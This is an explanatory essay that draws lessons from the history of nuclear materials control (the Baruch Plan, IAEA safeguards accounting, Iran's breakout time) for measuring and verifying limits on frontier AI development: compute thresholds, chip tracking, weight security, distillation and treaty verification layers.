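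Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Newspapers had quoted a high official as predicting that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay, which would have made control nearly hopeless. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. The group also understood from geologists that rich deposits of both metals formed only under very special conditions. Uranium therefore looked both necessary and scarce enough to monitor.

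They claimed only that this would hold for the next decade or two. They ruled out fusion on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952. Their conclusion still held because fusion weapons need a fission explosion to set them off. They also overestimated how scarce uranium would be. Prospectors later found it in many countries, and today's international safeguards do not apply to ore. Controls shifted to uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, which are much harder than mining.

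### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants unanimously rejected a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors, though they had started with that idea, as many people did in 1945. The same mines, reactors and enrichment plants can serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended.

Barnard and his fellow consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. They also thought an agency that only policed others would fall behind technically and would not recognize a new kind of factory. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the consultants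 warned that this was "not a law of nature". The gas centrifuge later proved them right, because centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less electricity, which makes them easier to hide.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. The Authority would itself carry out all the activities they considered dangerous, which were mining, enrichment, making plutonium and research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under license. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed no country would be left with all of them.

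This plan made violations much easier to recognize. When countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to track what happens to the ore. Under the plan, only the Authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". The Authority's staff would also be doing the most advanced work, so they would know what to look for.

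### The claim about denaturing

The consultants wanted to leave much of nuclear power in national hands, and they relied on Oppenheimer's idea of denaturing, which meant mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry and would have to build a separation plant. The report said that no known method could make effective bombs from denatured uranium-235 or plutonium without removing the denaturant, but that both would still work as fuel. It estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

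The report said that better methods might one day change this, but the public discussion made denaturing sound like a guarantee. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer. In April 1946 the State Department published their statement that denaturing could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. With some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but still possible. Building plants to reverse denaturing would take one to three years, but a country that already had such plants could produce bombs within months. The scientists partly blamed secrecy for the confusion, because the report had left out the technical facts that would have shown how much protection denaturing gave.

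Zaidi and Dafoe consider denaturing a speculative technical fix on which the plan depended too heavily, and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. The idea worked out better for uranium than for plutonium. The IAEA treats uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 as unusable in a bomb without further enrichment, so diluting it below that level does roughly what the consultants hoped. But the agency counts plutonium as directly usable unless at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, a far higher share than in the plutonium from ordinary spent fuel.

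### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations commission that it had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and had changed their plan. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great-power veto in the Security Council, and he left much of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium.

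Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

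Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their country's survival, and any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed for a time. Many American officials thought they could keep a monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb, with help from spies in the American project. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the outcome. They think a different outcome would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or much less conflict between the two countries in Europe and Asia.

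One case with limited Soviet evidence cannot prove this, but other evidence supports it. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The study also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The consultants had identified the right material to control, but that could not make the two governments trust each other.

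### The Nth Country Experiment

Scientists kept explaining that the bomb had no single secret, but some Americans thought they could keep it from spreading by protecting one. In September 1945, about 70 percent of those polled opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent expected other countries to build a bomb anyway. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design provided.

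The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967. "Nth country" was the planners' term for whichever state might get the bomb next. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified information. It gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers but no classified material. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression.

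By the end of 1966 Dobson and Selden had a design, and in April 1967 it underwent a "hypothetical test" on paper. They then briefed officials for months without being told whether it would have worked, until James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The National Security Archive, a research group, published newly declassified records of the experiment in January 2025 and notes that censors removed almost all the technical content.

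The result suggests that secrecy about bomb design was a weak barrier even in the 1960s, at least against a government that could hire good physicists. But Frank said the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three could have done it. They also never had to build anything. Frank pointed out that stolen blueprints would convey only some of the understanding needed to make a weapon, because much of it comes from practice.

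The three designers had no fissile material either. According to an appendix to their report, producing plutonium would be the main cost of a small country's weapon. A typical estimate was $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. This difference matters to a government deciding what to control, because three people had produced a design in about three years, while making the material would take an industrial plant, which other countries are more likely to notice.

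### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set up a system close to the one the 1946 consultants had rejected. Countries own their nuclear plants, promise to use them peacefully and let IAEA inspectors check that they do. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the controls they could agree on, even when these were not the most foolproof. The inspectors therefore needed rules for deciding how much missing material mattered and how quickly they had to notice it.

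The IAEA defines the amount as a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a country would still have to enrich the uranium further. These figures allow for material lost during processing, so they are not critical masses. Moore points out that people often wrongly describe them as the minimum needed for a bomb.

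The time limit depends on how quickly a country could turn the stolen material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency assumes that the country has already built the necessary facilities and tested the rest of the device.

| Material | Estimated time to make metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
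| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA's traditional goals were to detect a sudden theft within about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A one-month goal is too slow for metal that a country could use in a weapon within ten days. An advisory group proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, but the agency kept using them.

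Inspectors check the amount much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Over each accounting period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 950 and has 245 left. Five kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

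Accounting works well when inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, but much less well at plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, a measurement error of 1 percent makes the annual balance uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

A theft would have to be even larger for inspectors to detect it with confidence. If the 80 kilograms is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors who want false alarms in only 5 percent of years have to ignore any apparent loss below about 130 kilograms. They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it came to about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

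More frequent accounting helps, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error. In one month the plant handles about 670 kilograms, and 1 percent of that is 6.7 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty over a year is about 23 kilograms. But if one badly calibrated instrument causes them all, they add up to 80 kilograms again. A thief could also take an amount each month that is smaller than the measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and checks on how operators run the plant.

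Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium after about 25 years of operation. Japan later cut the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating how much had gone into waste or decayed. Nobody showed that any had gone into a weapon, but the accounts alone were not enough to rule it out.

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits the argument by Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that inspectors could not meet the detection goal at large plants like this one. Miller thought it fair to judge safeguards by the agency's own goals, partly because strict accounting also discourages theft by insiders.

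Other critics think the goals themselves are too loose. In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had put seismic stations in Kazakhstan, called the existing significant quantities outdated, technically wrong and dangerous, and called for an eightfold cut. Police had been seizing kilograms of stolen Russian nuclear material at the time. Smaller quantities would be safer for a country worried about its neighbor, but large plants already have trouble meeting the present goal. After an eightfold cut, the 80-kilogram uncertainty at the example plant would equal 80 significant quantities.

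### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear center at Tuwaitha. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha.

The earlier inspectors had accurately checked Iraq's list, as their job required, but Iraq had left its weapons program off it. One of the program's methods used large electromagnets, a technique the Manhattan Project had developed and the United States had long abandoned as inefficient. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors might not recognize a factory that used an unfamiliar principle. Iraq's method was well known, but hardly anyone expected a country to use it again.

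Inspectors later learned that Iraq had also planned to use its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The war interrupted the work. Even with accurate accounts, the world would have learned only that the fuel was gone, perhaps after some delay.

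The IAEA responded in 1993 with a program of reforms called 93+2. Some reforms, such as wiping surfaces with cloth and analyzing the dust for traces of undeclared enrichment, needed no new legal powers. Others needed each country's consent, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report on more of their nuclear activities, including mining and research, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. According to Asterisk, it was in force in about 140 states in 2023.

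The IAEA now also studies each country as a whole. Its analysts list the plausible routes the country could take to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, including routes that combine known plants with secret ones, and decide where inspectors should look. They do not judge whether the country's leaders intend to take any of them. In countries with the Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use if it finds no sign to the contrary. Before 1991, it could vouch mainly for material a country had declared.

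### Iran's breakout time

In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, diplomats used a single number to show how dangerous Iran's program was. This was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb once it decided to. Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist who was then US energy secretary, negotiated many of the details with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization. Scientists at the US national laboratories calculated how each proposed limit would change breakout time.

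The basic calculation is simple. Specialists measure enrichment in separative work units, which describe how much sorting of isotopes a plant has to do:

breakout time = separative work needed ÷ separative work the centrifuges can do per year

Producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges could do a little under one unit a year. The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of them, which gives a breakout time of about a year.

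Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as the deal allowed, and had several tons of low-enriched uranium. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from that material takes only about 1,500 units of enrichment work, because most of the work goes into the early stages. Iran's centrifuges could have done that in about two months, close to the two to three months that American officials gave at the time. Reducing the number of centrifuges would not have been enough, so the agreement also limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Negotiators could use the formula to trade one limit against another, such as a few more centrifuges for a smaller stock. The laboratories' calculations also had to cover how Iran might rearrange its machines, how often they broke down and how quickly it could install better ones.

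Breakout time does not include the months or years Iran would need to turn the material into a weapon, so it can make the danger seem closer than it is. It also assumes that Iran would use plants the inspectors know about, so it can understate the danger if Iran has a secret plant. That is why the agreement let inspectors monitor centrifuge production and follow uranium from Iran's ore-processing plants for 25 years. Scientists could not determine from physics whether a year was the right target, because that depended on how quickly other governments would notice a violation, agree on what it meant and act.

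The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. The calculations were good enough to design the limits, but either government could still abandon them.

### How much technical controls mattered

Scientists identified something governments could control, but that does not show that the controls kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, observed that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. He had little evidence, since France had just become the fourth country to test one. Many more countries have since gained the ability, and about two dozen keep some of the necessary technology as a hedge.

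Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, credits politics with much of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia if they gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. Sanctions and the threat of force discouraged cheating. Robichaud suspects that a global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered even more. South Africa dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security assurances. A lack of fissile material cannot explain any of these decisions.

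Controls on material also failed against governments that were determined enough. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan built its enrichment program with stolen centrifuge designs and parts bought abroad. In 1992 the IAEA's chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

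Political pressure often depended on technical controls, so the two are not rival explanations. India's test led exporters to tighten their rules and form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for selling sensitive equipment. They could write those rules only because specialists knew which items were hard to make and had few other uses. Controls also reassured governments that a neighbor was not secretly building a bomb, which made their own restraint less risky.

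In the early 1970s South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program, partly because it feared that American troops would leave. It arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, which would have been hard to build alone and was hard to buy secretly. The United States found out and threatened to reconsider its security and nuclear ties with South Korea, which canceled the purchase in 1976. Washington had time to act because South Korea still needed plutonium, and South Korea had reason to comply because it depended on American protection.

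## What can be measured and limited in AI

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which is scarce, detectable and hard to replace. Building a frontier AI model takes chips, energy, training compute, algorithms, data and skilled people, and the result is a file of weights that anyone with a copy can run. None of these is as easy to control as fissile material, though chips come closest.

| Ingredient | Necessary | Scarce | Detectable | Hard to replace |
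|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | In factories and big data centers, but less so after smuggling | Partly, since weaker chips can do the work more slowly |
| Energy | Yes | In some places | Yes, at large sites | No, any power source will do |
| Training compute | Yes, but the amount needed keeps falling | In large amounts | Only roughly from outside | Partly, through better algorithms or copying a stronger model |
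| Algorithms | Yes | No | Hardly | Often not |
| Data | Yes | Partly | Hardly | Often not, since models can write new training data |
| Weights | Yes, to run a model | Until someone copies or releases them | Hardly | For some months, until rivals catch up |
| Skilled people | Yes, so far | Yes | Partly | Less so as AI does more of the research |

Governments have little hope of controlling algorithms, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to each other. Skilled people are easier to watch, and in 1940 Frisch and Peierls suggested keeping track of a German chemist for that reason. But AI models now do a share of the research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, proposed publishing how large that share is. As that share grows, the number of researchers will be a worse measure of what a laboratory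 can do.

### Chips and where they are

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and depends on machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of AI chips. People who want to regulate AI through computing power compare this supply chain to uranium enrichment plants, which are also few and hard to copy.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the parallel. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. How long that will take is disputed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should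 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American policy at the time, so his estimate is not neutral.

That same week the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Unlike plutonium, which a country must possess to use in a bomb, chips can be used from abroad to train a model. Export controls therefore have to cover the use of chips as well as their sale.

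AI chips are also spread so widely that inspectors who visited only the leading laboratories would probably miss most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *AI scaling* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Adding the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

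### Estimating a training run

The compute used in a training run is simple to calculate for anyone who knows four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The run performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3 × 10^26.

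With cooling, such a cluster would draw very roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. But the legal thresholds are lower than 3 × 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. The example cluster would pass the European threshold in three days and the Californian one in a month. About 3,200 of the same chips could reach 10^25 in 90 days while drawing around 5 megawatts, a normal load for a commercial data center.

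Outsiders usually know the number of chips better than the other inputs. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it mainly from the hardware and how long the developer used it. If utilization could be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent, that uncertainty alone makes the highest estimate two and a half times the lowest. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that the largest estimate in the database, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. About half of the notable models had no figure, including many of the newest.

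On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed measures of progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. American seismologists had made a similar mistake with Soviet tests in the 1970s and 1980s, when they had a sound formula but had to guess one of its values. Anthropic and the Soviet Union each had the information that outside observers lacked.

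Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, which may leave out the strongest. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more compute, in a reply to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. backslashN was worried because plans for international agreements rely on inspectors being able to watch every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less compute than previously thought, there are more such clusters than the plans allow for.

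### Why a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale, so that they could compare models from different years that had never taken the same test. Their estimate of the gain in efficiency is about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes C operations today takes C/6^t after t years:

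| | Operations for the same ability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | about 32,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 5,400 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 |

A plutonium threshold goes out of date far more slowly than a compute threshold, because the physics of the chain reaction does not change. Better bomb designs need less plutonium, but after half a century of weapons design, even the Natural Resources Defense Council wanted only an eightfold cut in the IAEA's significant quantities. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a compute threshold would need the same cut after 14 months.

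The sixfold rate is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, argues that the compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster. A critic replied that this result depends heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. That objection matters for measuring how fast the best methods improve. Non-proliferation, however, is concerned with how soon others can reach a given level, even if the first model to reach it was inefficient.

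However, a small developer might gain less than sixfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method saves 10 percent or so at 10^20 operations but cuts the compute needed to a quarter at 10^25. The last row of the table is therefore a rough warning rather than a forecast about any particular group with 900 chips.

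Regulators also face the opposite problem, because more companies pass any fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in December 2026 that even 10^26 misses some highly capable models, and said the company had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). So the reasons for raising and for lowering the threshold both get stronger every year. By the sixfold estimate, cutting the threshold to a tenth makes up for about 15 months of progress.

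It has also become harder to decide what to count as training compute. When European officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers now rely much more on later stages, and on data that other models produce. A company that counted only the first stage could report a low figure for a very capable model.

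Thresholds can still be useful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using them as a first filter to decide which models deserve tests and risk assessments. It also recommended that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures. Such a filter can misclassify some models without much harm, but an international limit, with sanctions for anyone who exceeded it, would have to be much more precise.

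### Measuring the model instead of the ingredients

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of training. A related measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely continuations.

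A limit on loss would stay useful longer than a limit on compute, since an algorithmic improvement that makes a model better should also lower its loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in response and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he also listed drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

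Only the laboratory can measure the loss of an unreleased model, and the result depends on the text used for the test. Inspectors would need an agreed set of test passages, kept secret so that no one could train a model on them, and proof that the laboratory had run them through the right model. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because they can weigh a sample on their own scales.

### Stolen weights, open weights and distillation

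All of these limits apply to making a model, so someone who obtains a finished one can ignore them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte in size. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in little more than two hours. Running it requires far fewer chips than training it. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

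Laboratories can make the theft of a model's weights slower and easier to notice. One method is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Such a limit is practical because the answers sent to customers are small compared with the model. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days. The limit helps only if the laboratory controls every route by which data can leave and watches its own staff. Outside inspectors would have to see the laboratory's security arrangements to confirm that it does both.

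Many developers release their models' weights on purpose. Other companies can then build products on the model, researchers can study it, and users don't have to send their data to the developer. But nobody can recall a released model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. AI Frontiers argues that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less need for large stockpiles of controlled chips, and a regime based on controlling those chips will be less effective. That seems right for harms that a model a few months behind the frontier can already cause. It applies less to dangers that only the newest models pose, where a delay of some months could give defenders time to prepare.

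In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

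Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one unnamed US official called it the main reason the gap between the two countries' models was narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors.

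The best evidence of distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's outputs, is in the American companies' records of which accounts sent which questions. A government that wanted to limit distillation would depend on those records and on the companies' willingness to turn away paying customers. A power company can sell electricity without giving its customers plutonium, but the outputs an AI laboratory sells are the same ones a rival can train on.

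### How inspectors might check an agreement

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), one of the works in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker examined how inspectors had checked nuclear agreements and what that implied for an agreement to limit AI. He was cautiously hopeful, and thought that with enough preparation, checking AI projects that use thousands of specialized chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation would include developing inspection methods that protect secrets and setting up an incomplete first system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will.

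Two years later Baker and colleagues worked out what such a system might contain. Inspectors would check that a country's declared AI work was what it claimed, and that it had no undeclared work. Iraq's undeclared nuclear work, discovered in 1991, had shown that the first check is not enough. The team described six layers of verification. Each could, in its full form, check compliance on its own, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat.

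The first layer is security features built into the chip, which can make it run only approved software and keep a signed record of what it did, without revealing the data to anyone. Some versions are already common because companies want them for ordinary security. But a chip's owner has plenty of time to take it apart and extract its secret keys, and a buyer may suspect that the supplier has hidden something in it. Governments might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

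The second layer consists of devices on the cables between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and a device that both sides had examined could compare that traffic with the work the laboratory had declared. The third layer uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much work the chips are doing in total. A secure computer then repeats samples of the declared work to check whether the results match.

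The other three layers are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage, all of which rely on people. They need little new technology and have long precedents. No one can say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

| Layer | What exists | What is missing | What laboratories would supply |
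|---|---|---|---|
| Features in chips | Basic versions | Security against a hostile state that owns the chips | Logs, and access to the code they run |
| Devices on cables | Designs on paper | Tested devices, and ways to interpret the traffic | Permission to install them, and a description of each job |
| Sensors and repeated work | Power meters | Protection against faked code and data, and computers both sides trust | Saved versions of the model, training data and code |
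| Whistleblowers | Precedents and ready procedures | Evidence that they would catch a state | Legal protection and freedom from secrecy agreements |
| Interviews | Precedents | Reliable ways to spot lies | Access to staff |
| Intelligence | Existing agencies | Proof that a third party could check | Nothing willingly |

The third layer works much like an audit of nuclear material. In the example above, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 9 million chip-days. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, nearly a third of the total, and would be hard to miss. A run of 10^25 operations would take only 290,000 chip-days, or about 3 percent. Inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of the cluster's time to rule out the smaller run.

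Inspectors could not repeat all the declared work without a second cluster of the same size, so they would have to check samples. During training, a laboratory regularly saves a copy of the weights. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, start from the first, repeat the declared training and see whether they arrived at the second. If 3 percent of the records were false, about 100 random checks would give them a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false record. They would detect it only if it failed the check, and laboratories might be able to design code and data that pass, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

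Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more willing to rely on simple technology. They argue that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find, especially if a country splits a training run among many sites. For example, seven sites of 5,000 chips each could together perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

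A network of servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so a thief who extracted the key could make a different device reply from the approved place.

Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. The outside link would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would then know, without seeing any code, that the chips were not part of a large training run. This limit would need small changes to existing equipment, but it would also restrict legitimate uses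 of the chips.

Both groups of researchers conclude that governments could eventually verify an agreement but can't yet rely on the technical methods. Scher and Thiergart found that most methods needed years of development and that repeating work on computers both sides trusted was "a tall order". They think physical access can often make up for missing technology. The Soviet Union refused such access for decades, and it is not clear that the United States or China would now let the other's inspectors into a data center.

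A newer proposal would limit the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want laboratories to log each job's chip time, model and purpose. In their example, research on capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They admit that a basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that a stronger one could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to tell 66 percent from 20, but in the 100,000-chip example, 6 percent of the chip time would still allow a secret run of nearly 2 × 10^25 operations.

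Inspectors in this scheme would also have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Making a model more reliable may improve both its safety and its usefulness, and a laboratory would have a strong incentive to describe such work as safety research.

### Why evaluations are weaker evidence than seismic readings

Governments want to know what a model can do, and limits on compute address this only indirectly. Capability evaluations test it directly, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable for detecting harm in advance. Methods for examining a model's internal workings have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

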